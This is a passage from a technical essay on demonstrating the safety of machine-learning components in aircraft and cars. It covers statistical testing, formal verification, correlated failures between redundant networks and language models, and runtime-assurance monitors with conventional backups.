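The argument then depends on what justifies the 90 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent, the formula requires no testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. That would justify trusting the car, but not its network. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as regulators require are often wrong, and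 an assessor should allow for this when choosing θ. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim of a rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

The method gives much less confidence after a failure, and a vague log can make a component look better than a detailed one would. Salako and Muhammad consider a classifier that passes its test and then makes one error. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can regain 95 per cent confidence after a further clean run. If it also records that the error was a false alarm, confidence may fall to zero permanently, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a good classifier almost never raises false alarms, in which case a single one shows that the classifier is bad. To recover, the assessor must justify a minimum rate for each type of error.

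Zhao and colleagues also calculate how many more miles a car needs when its operating domain changes. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the car will be at least as safe there, it needs 19 million more clean miles. At 80 per cent confidence, it needs 170 million more, which is more than it would need if the assessor started again with the original 90 per cent prior. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops a similar method that gives partial weight to miles from the earlier setting.

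### Searching for rare failures

Most cases in a representative test are easy. Importance sampling uses a larger share of difficult ones and corrects for this by weighting each case by its probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose the sun is low behind the sign in one encounter in 1,000. A plain sample of 1,000 encounters would contain about one of these. The testers instead simulate 500 encounters with a low sun and 500 without, and the detector misses the sign in 100 of the low-sun cases and none of the others. Each low-sun case has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated miss rate is therefore 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, and at that rate a plain sample of 1,000 would probably have contained no misses.

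This estimate is less reliable than it looks. By the rule of three, 500 encounters in ordinary light without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of 0.6 per cent in those conditions, which is 30 times the budget. Importance sampling gives precise information about the dangers testers know to look for, but much less about the rest.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates failure probability using a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts where the real system will fail. In each round, an algorithm chooses three new cases to simulate: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. It then updates the surrogate with the results. After the last round, it calculates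 the failure probability from the surrogate's predictions, weighted by how often each situation is expected to arise.

They tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft developed by the company Xwing. A flight simulator generated the images, and the algorithm varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. It found 571 failures in 999 simulated cases, while plain sampling would have found about six. The estimated probability of missing the runway was 5.8 × 10⁻³. Durand and colleagues compared this figure with their budget of 10⁻⁴ per approach, which the detector exceeded by a factor of 58. They suggest several remedies, including switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

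The method was useful because it showed both that the detector failed and where. It is less suitable for showing that a detector meets a strict failure budget. Its estimates were within 1 per cent of the known answers on three artificial problems, but the failure regions in those problems were large enough to find. The surrogate could miss a small failure region between the simulated cases. The final calculation used a grid of 500 × 500 points, which is practical with two variables but not with ten. A real approach also varies in weather, light, roll angle and airport.

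The result also depends on how often each situation is assumed to occur, as Moss and colleagues emphasise. The two papers assume different distributions of angle and distance and report 333 and 33 rounds, yet both give exactly 5.8 × 10⁻³. The second digit is therefore hard to trust, but the detector would exceed its failure budget even if the estimate were ten times too high.

### Bounds from the training data

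A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can perform on new inputs than on its training data. Kaindl and Kramer give the typical form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + f(H, D, δ)

Here H is the set of models that the training algorithm could have produced, D is the training data, and f is a penalty that grows with the complexity of H. With this bound, developers would need no separate test data. But a deep network has enough parameters to fit almost any dataset, so the traditional penalties are too large to be useful. Newer bounds were also too loose when Kaindl and Kramer wrote in 2020, but they often ranked models in the right order, so they could help a team choose between two networks.

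Better mathematics would not make the bounds low enough for strict budgets. A million independent examples without an error cannot distinguish a perfect network from one that fails once in ten million inputs, so a bound based on them alone cannot go much below the 3 × 10⁻⁶ given by the failure-free rule. Like that rule, the bounds assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the data. Kaindl and Kramer propose adding difficult examples until the bound is low enough, but acknowledge that this may violate the assumption.

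### Proofs about networks

Formal verification proves mathematically that every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. Because it does not rely on sampling, it could in principle support a budget of 10⁻⁹. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its original design looked up each advisory in a very large table, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

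Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 internal ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Fixing which units pass numbers on reduces the network to linear equations. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to check one by one, so the program splits the problem into cases only where it has to. For 42 of the networks, it proved that if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never advises "clear of conflict". It found inputs that violated some other properties, which is also useful to a designer.

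The proof covers a continuous range of situations, each of which an engineer can describe with five numbers. If such a range included all but 10⁻⁹ of the encounters in use, the proof could support a claim that this one error meets the budget for catastrophic failures. It would not show whether the turn the component advises instead avoids the collision. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

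Image networks are much harder to verify formally. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers were slow, limited to small networks, and unable to handle realistic aerospace models. Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can verify some convolutional networks (the usual type for images) with millions of parameters, but generally only for very small changes to a given image. Xwing's runway detector uses ResNet-50, which alone has about 25 million parameters.

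Another obstacle besides size is that no one can write down the set of all images that contain a No Entry sign. Verifiers instead prove a property called local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. This protects against some kinds of camera noise, but it does not establish a failure rate. A network could be provably robust around 99 per cent of its test images and still miss every sign in fog. There are three reasons for this gap. First, the answer may stay the same and be wrong. Second, the next real image will almost certainly lie outside the small region around any tested image, since even a slight movement of the aircraft changes many pixels by more than the permitted amount. Third, the proof does not establish how often each kind of image occurs, which Pai's formula requires.

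### The record of driverless cars

The largest body of evidence about learned software in a safety-critical role comes from driverless taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, using data up to January 2025 (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). Waymo's researchers led the study, but they counted Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

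| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed, between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Suspected serious injury or worse, all crashes | 85% | 39% to 99% |

The intervals are wider for more serious crashes because there are fewer of them. The data are strong evidence about crashes with injuries and reasonable evidence about serious injuries, but they cannot settle the question of deaths. Human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over the same distance at the rate Zhao and colleagues used, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. The fleet was driving two million miles a week in October 2025, and at that pace it would need more than two and a half years to cover the 275 million miles that the failure-free rule requires.

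Passing that test would still fall far short of meeting aviation's strictest budget. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. At the same speed, 56.7 million miles take about 2.3 million hours. Even if an event never occurred in that time, the record could not support a claim that its rate is below 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Waymo also changed its software during the period, so the record covers several versions.

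The crash rate measures a top event in the fault tree, so it depends on the whole car, including its other sensors, conventional software and remote assistants. The network that detects pedestrians could miss people often without raising the crash rate if a radar or a cautious planning rule stops the car in time. An entire hazard can also be absent from crash data. For example, Waymo knew of no collisions in the school bus violations that led to its 2025 recall.

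### Evidence for each budget

The table below applies the failure-free rule to budgets per hour of operation, using civil aviation's severity classes. The third column gives the hours an assessor needs if they are 90 per cent confident before testing that the component fails 100 times less often than its budget allows.

| Budget per hour | Clean hours needed | With a strong prior | Evidence that could support it for a learned component |
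|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 750 | A test programme with a few vehicles |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 7,500 | A longer trial with a small fleet, with simulation to find weak spots |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 75,000 | A large fleet running one version of the software, or simulation checked against real operation |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 750,000 | The largest driverless fleets, if the software and operating domain stayed the same |
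| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 7.5 million | No practical test of the component alone; proofs might contribute for small networks with a few measurable inputs |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 75 million | As for 10⁻⁷, but the proof would have to cover all but one in 100 million hours of operation |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 750 million | No test or simulation now available; the system needs protection that does not depend on the component |

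## Checking whether failures are independent

A designer who cannot show that one learned component meets a strict budget may add a second. Suppose two sign detectors each miss one sign in 1,000, and the crew gets no warning only if both miss. The analyst puts the two misses under an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities to get 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. By the failure-free rule, testing one detector to 10⁻³ takes 3,000 encounters, while testing the pair to 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million. Multiplying avoids nearly all of that testing, but it is valid only if the detectors fail independently.

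The rule that holds in every case is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is B's ordinary failure probability. But if fog defeats both detectors, B will fail much more often when A has failed, and the true probability that both fail will be higher than the figure calculated at the AND gate.

### The beta factor

Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The simplest correction for it is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of each channel's failures that come from causes shared with the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p,

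P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. In a fault tree, the shared cause becomes a basic event of its own:

```
Both detectors miss the sign (top event)     about 10⁻⁴
└── OR
    ├── One shared cause defeats both        10⁻⁴
    └── Separate failures coincide           8 × 10⁻⁷
        └── AND
            ├── Detector A fails alone       9 × 10⁻⁴
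            └── Detector B fails alone       9 × 10⁻⁴
```

If the detectors share a tenth of their failures, both are a hundred times more likely to fail together than the AND gate calculation alone would indicate. If the designer makes each detector ten times more reliable and β stays the same, the probability that both fail drops only tenfold, to 10⁻⁵, instead of a hundredfold. A third detector exposed to the same shared causes would hardly help. If the top event is catastrophic, the design also breaks the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause such an event, because the shared cause is a minimal cut set with one member.

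Engineers can estimate β, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its backup, from past failure records for pumps and valves. If the backup is a second copy of the same program or neural network, β is 1 for all failures except hardware faults, so the copy protects only against hardware faults.

Testers can measure β by counting how often detector B fails when detector A fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that β is below 0.1, they need about 30 failures of A during which B works every time. If A fails once per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 30,000 encounters. If the detectors were independent, B would fail in only one in 1,000 of A's failures. Showing that its rate is no higher than this takes 3,000 failures of A, and so 3 million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification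 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems with the strictest failure budgets.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

For conventional software, engineers hoped to avoid shared faults by N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. (Leveson later developed STPA.)

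Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, and every program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

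Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have occurred on about 126 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

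About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification, and the joint failures involved programs from both universities.

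Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students criticised the experiment. They said it lacked a rigorous development method, its programs were tested too little before acceptance, and its problem was too small to allow much diversity. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

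Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. They found no sign that the UCLA team had analysed joint failures. They also pointed out that their programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, lower than the rates published from earlier UCLA experiments. The best evidence in the reply is a NASA study of 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's. That study, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

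The reply is convincing on independence, though all these programs were small and written by students. Extra versions can still help. By the figures in the reply, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of inputs, compared with 7 × 10⁻⁴ for single programs. That is a large improvement, but independent failures would have given a rate of about 10⁻⁶, some forty times lower. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

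Cost was long the main obstacle to N-version programming. Language models can now write extra versions cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method. But the versions' failures are still not independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the programs failed independently.

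### Why separate versions fail together

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together even though the programmers did not copy from one another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let q(x) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that fail on input x. Suppose a project picks two of these versions at random. For a given x, each fails with probability q(x), and the failure of one does not affect the other, so both fail with probability q(x)². In use, the input also varies, and x occurs with probability P(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

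```
P(one version fails)  = Σ P(x) · q(x)   = E[q]
P(both versions fail) = Σ P(x) · q(x)²  = E[q²]

= E[q]² + Var(q)
```

E[q] is the average of q over the inputs, and the last step uses the definition of variance, Var(q) = E[q²] − E[q]². The first term, E[q]², is the result from an AND gate. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. The AND gate therefore underestimates the probability of joint failure whenever difficulty varies, even if the teams worked in complete isolation.

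When the first version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second version is more likely to fail on it too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. The probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

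The gap can be much larger for rare failures. Suppose q is 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 10⁻³, and two fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. This is the same joint probability as for β = 0.1, even though no component has broken. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same reasoning to hardware, where the conditions of use can make several components more likely to fail at once.

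Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Assuming a plausible spread of difficulty and an average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per version, they found that it would need 17. Five would be enough if versions failed independently. Beyond some point, adding versions can make the system worse, because a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong answer on an input that defeats 60 per cent of possible versions.

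Littlewood and colleagues say that q(x) probably can't be estimated for conventional programs, because doing so would take many separately written versions. This is easier with neural networks. A team can train fifty networks from different random starting points and count how many get each test image wrong. The share of images on which both networks in a random pair fail directly estimates E[q²]. This estimate describes an average pair, so the team would still have to test the two networks it puts in the aircraft.

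### Using different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions that come from deliberately different methods. If method A produces versions with difficulty qA(x) and method B produces versions with difficulty qB(x), then

P(both fail) = E[qA] · E[qB] + Cov(qA, qB)

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two channels can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

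Suppose an ordinary camera misses 19 people in 10,000 at night and one in 10,000 by day, while a thermal camera has the opposite rates because people stand out less against warm daytime ground. If half the encounters are at night, each camera misses one person in 1,000 on average. If their misses are independent within each condition, both cameras miss the same person with probability 0.0019 × 0.0001 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, by day or at night. This is about a fifth of the 10⁻⁶ expected if their misses were independent across all encounters.

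One shared difficulty can cancel this advantage. If each camera misses one person in ten in dense fog, and one encounter in 1,000 is in dense fog, fog contributes 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ to the probability that both cameras miss a person. This is about fifty times more than day and night contribute together.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify a claim of negative covariance for a real system. When they treated the two universities in Knight and Leveson's data as two methods, the covariance was positive. Still, if two methods are equally reliable, using both should on average give a better pair of programs than using one method twice. If the second method is much less reliable, the mixed pair can be worse, however different its failures are.

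Keeping teams apart can also restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 for this reason. Airbus used it in the A320, though the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. A gap in the requirements will affect every version that follows them, so Boeing's reasoning applies equally to learned components.

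### Twelve images of the same sign

The same mathematics applies when a single network processes several images of the same sign. In Pai's emergency braking example, a miss rate of 0.1 per image gave a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of missing a sign, within the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but only if errors on the 12 images were independent.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of signs are hard, perhaps because they are faded, and the network misses a hard sign in 90 per cent of images. For the average miss rate to stay at 0.1, the rate for the other signs must be about 0.092.

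| | Share of signs | Miss rate per image | Chance of missing the sign | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard signs | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9995 | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| Other signs | 99% | 0.092 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The network's score on single images is exactly what Pai requires, yet the component misses about one sign in 100, fifty times its budget. It would meet the budget only if no more than about one sign in 6,700 were this hard.

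Difficulty need not come in two sharp groups. If miss rates vary smoothly between signs, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1) with an average of 0.1, the result depends on the correlation between errors on two images of the same sign:

| Correlation between errors | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
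| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Just within it |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻³ | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻² | 360 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.01 between failures is enough to use up almost the whole safety margin, and failures on images taken a tenth of a second apart are probably much more strongly correlated. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some idea of how much the correlation can vary. Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail, then ran the programs again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault.

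The team can check for this problem before it runs the full test of 15,000 signs. If the images were independent, the number of missed images per sign would have a variance of 12 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.08. In the example with 1 per cent of hard signs, the variance is about 1.9. The team would usually be able to detect this difference with 1,000 signs, and could learn what makes a sign hard by examining the signs with the most misses.

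### Measured correlation between networks

If two networks have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is small, the second term dominates and the result is close to ρp. The correlation between two networks' errors is then approximately equal to their beta factor, so an analyst could in principle estimate β by measuring that correlation.

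The closest measurement to the sign detector example comes from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers 17 models that answer questions about images. Errors had an average correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. If a correlation of 0.53 also held for two detectors that each miss one sign in 1,000, both would miss about one sign in 1,900, so adding the second detector would cut the risk by slightly less than half. This estimate is rough, because errors on a benchmark are much more common than one in 1,000, and rare errors might have a higher or lower correlation.

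Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. This is a problem for designers, who naturally want to combine the two best networks available.

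These percentages leave out questions that only one model got wrong, so they are not beta factors. For a detector that answers only "sign" or "no sign", two wrong answers always agree, so the analyst needs to know how often both are wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) comes close to directly testing Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, using numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied almost independently around its average for that question. Across questions, however, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9 on the first of four datasets, and those of two answers from different models had a correlation of about 0.6. Some questions were hard for every model. Averaging 15 models would have reduced their bias by a factor of 3.9 if their errors had been independent,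 but on that dataset it did not reduce the bias at all. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this.

Error correlations can overstate how much models have in common, because when an unlikely event happens, even sensible forecasters who work separately will all be wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters face the same effect, but the paper puts their error correlations at only 0.1 to 0.3.

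Voting among many models can fail in the way Eckhardt and Lee predicted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so on about 14 per cent of them a correct answer was available but lost the vote. The weaker models in the group account for part of the loss.

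A model's maker is a poor guide to which models to combine. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, the opposite of the usual pattern. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Choosing models by a measure of predicted diversity may help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way repeated the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

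All these experiments gave the models the same inputs. A camera and a radar receive different signals, so the errors of networks that use them may well be less correlated. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that although different sensors reduce shared physical failures, they don't guarantee that the processing behind them fails independently. Three cameras of the same kind offer even less protection. In the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, the example network performed worst at night, and darkness affects all three cameras at the same time.

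### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a network fail, for example by putting a specially designed sticker on a sign. Such inputs often transfer, meaning that an alteration designed to defeat one network also defeats others. An attacker can therefore develop the sticker on a different network without access to the one in the aircraft. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that every learned checker added to a system is exposed to these attacks, and to malicious examples planted in training data that several developers use.

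Eckhardt and Lee's formula weights each input by how often it occurs in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the inputs with the highest q(x) and makes them occur. Neither independence nor an average correlation therefore describes attacks well. The analyst should give the attack its own basic event outside the AND gate, as with any other common cause. Suppose attackers have altered one sign in 100,000, every alteration defeats the first network, and half also defeat the second. Attacks alone then make both networks fail with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the 10⁻⁶ that the AND gate gave for the two detectors.

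Testers can measure the transfer rate by designing attacks on one network and trying them on the other. They should also design attacks against both networks together, as a well-informed attacker would, because these may succeed against both much more often. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate, since it depends on attackers' intentions and can change as soon as someone publishes a working method.

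### A checklist of shared causes

Before multiplying the failure probabilities of two learned channels, an analyst should look for the following causes.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both networks | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Neither training set contains signs in fog | Where each set came from, and how both networks perform in conditions that are rare in the data |
| Labels | The same instructions told labellers to skip damaged signs | Whether separate teams wrote the instructions, and what a third team finds when it relabels a sample |
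| Pretrained base | Both developers started from the same published model, which responds poorly to faded colours | The origin of each network's parameters, and how often the two fail on the same images |
| Sensors | Low sun dazzles two cameras that face the same way, or one power supply feeds both | Whether the sensors use different physical principles, power supplies and mountings |
| Operating domain | Both specifications leave out temporary signs | Whether two teams listed the conditions separately, and what each list lacks |
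| Developers | One team makes the same design choices, or the same misreading of a requirement, twice | Who built and tested each network, and how corrections to the requirements reach both teams |

A person who watches for the same hazard, such as a pilot, is also a channel. Fog that hides a sign from the camera will probably hide it from the pilot too.

An analyst who finds a shared cause should add it to the tree as a separate basic event. If nobody can estimate its probability, the cautious choice is to set β to 1 and give the second network no credit until tests on the actual pair support a lower value. The tests have to be repeated whenever either developer retrains its network, because the new version may share more errors with the other network even if its own error rate has fallen.

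## Adding a monitor or a backup

If tests cannot show that a learned component meets its failure budget, and a second learned component would share too many of its failures, designers usually add a simpler, conventional part and rely on it to check the learned component or take over from it. They verify that part by established methods.

### Four patterns

In a single-channel design, the learned component performs the function alone, so it carries the whole failure budget and needs the function's full development assurance level. Pai's taxiing alert uses this design. Fenn and colleagues accept it where safety requirements are minimal but think it is unlikely to be acceptable where they are stricter.

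The active-monitor pattern adds a runtime monitor that disconnects the component's output or marks it as invalid. This protects against wrong outputs but not against loss of the function, since a disconnected component provides no output. If the function needs level A, designers can typically develop the monitor to level A and the component it checks to level C.

A backup channel is a second component that takes over when the main one stops working. Aviation's guidelines allow a level A main channel with a level C backup if the two are sufficiently independent. When the main channel is a neural network, Fenn and colleagues suggest level C for the network and level A for the backup. But the main channel has to detect its own failures, and a network that overlooks a sign gives no indication that anything is wrong.

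Runtime assurance combines the last two patterns. A monitor watches the learned component, and a switch passes control to a verified backup when the monitor detects danger. Lui Sha devised the original version, the Simplex architecture, for control systems. For a function that needs level A, the levels would be as follows.

| Pattern | Learned component | Conventional parts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
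| Single channel | A | None | Nothing checks the output |
| Active channel with monitor | C | Monitor: A | The function is lost when the monitor rejects an output |
| Backup channel | C | Backup: A | The learned component must detect its own failures |
| Runtime assurance | C | Monitor, switch and backup: A | There must be a reliable monitor and a safe alternative |

Developers may claim the reduction from A to C only once in a design, and they must still show that the learned component meets level C, for which there is no agreed method. The monitor must correctly detect all the component's failure conditions everywhere in the operating domain, and no failure of the component may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that designers can meet the last requirement by keeping the monitor and the component separate, but doubt whether the others are feasible.

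The separation between a network and its monitor is easy to lose by accident. A network's developers usually write code that crops and rescales each image. If the monitor also uses the processed images, that code must meet level A, because a fault in it could corrupt the input to both.

### The monitor in the fault tree

Suppose a learned component produces a hazardous output 10⁻³ times per hour and its monitor catches 99 per cent of them. The analyst joins "the component is wrong" and "the monitor misses it" with an AND gate, which gives 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

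Now suppose that 5 per cent of the errors come from faults in a sensor that the monitor also uses, and that the monitor catches none of these. The tree needs another branch:

```
Hazardous output takes effect (top event)        about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour
└── OR
    ├── Sensor fault misleads both parts         5 × 10⁻⁵
    └── Monitor misses another kind of error     about 10⁻⁵
        └── AND
            ├── Component wrong for other reasons   9.5 × 10⁻⁴
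            └── Monitor misses the error            10⁻²
```

The shared sensor now accounts for 84 per cent of the risk, so improving the separate parts hardly helps, as with the beta factor for duplicated components. A monitor that caught 99.9 per cent of the other errors would lower the total only to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. Giving the original monitor its own sensor could bring the total back to about 10⁻⁵.

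The 99 per cent catch rate also needs evidence. The failure-free rule requires testers to see the monitor catch 300 errors in a row. At 10⁻³ errors per hour, that takes 300,000 hours, as long as testing the component and monitor together to 10⁻⁵. A monitor therefore saves testing only if engineers can establish its catch rate another way. They can inject artificial errors, though real ones may be harder to catch. If the monitor is simple enough, they can prove that it rejects every output that breaks a stated rule. For a catastrophic failure condition, with a budget of 10⁻⁹, the monitor could miss only one error in a million, and a proof is the only realistic evidence for that.

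### What a monitor needs to know

A proof is most practical when the rule concerns physical limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car approaching a wall. It isn't enough to check that the car has not hit the wall, because a car two feet away at 100 miles per hour is certain to hit it. The monitor has to check that the car can still stop:

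v² ≤ 2ad

Here v is the car's speed, d is its distance from the wall and a is its maximum deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 400 / 16 = 25 metres to stop. The monitor applies the brakes just before the distance falls to 25 metres.

This check uses the car's position, speed and braking performance, but no information about the controller that chose the speed. A more complicated neural network therefore doesn't make the monitor harder to verify, and engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller when they use runtime assurance.

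Engineers often cannot calculate all of an aircraft's safe states in advance, so the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and ends in a state it can maintain safely, such as circling at a safe height, the main controller keeps control. The guarantee depends on how well the simulation matches the real aircraft, and small errors matter more in longer simulations.

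Perception has no equivalent of the stopping formula. To check an output of "no pedestrian", a monitor has to determine whether a pedestrian is there, and the designers gave that task to the network because simpler methods were not good enough. Checking that the output has a sensible format or range catches few of the errors that matter.

Fenn and colleagues discuss a partial solution: an independent sensor that detects conditions known to make the network fail. For example, a light sensor could disable a camera system at dusk. It would not protect wheelchair users whom the network fails to detect in full daylight, because nobody has identified that weakness.

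Another solution works when the correct answers are already known. In the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, engineers can compare the small networks with the original table of advisories. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes keeping a lookup table of only the inputs that the network gets wrong. This can make even a poor network safe, but the table must be larger. Fenn and colleagues object that an earlier design of this type mainly saves memory and power. The network is still the only channel for most inputs, so engineers cannot reduce its assurance level. The method also cannot be extended to camera images, because no complete table of correct answers exists for them.

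### Runtime assurance in flight

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on the F-16 since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

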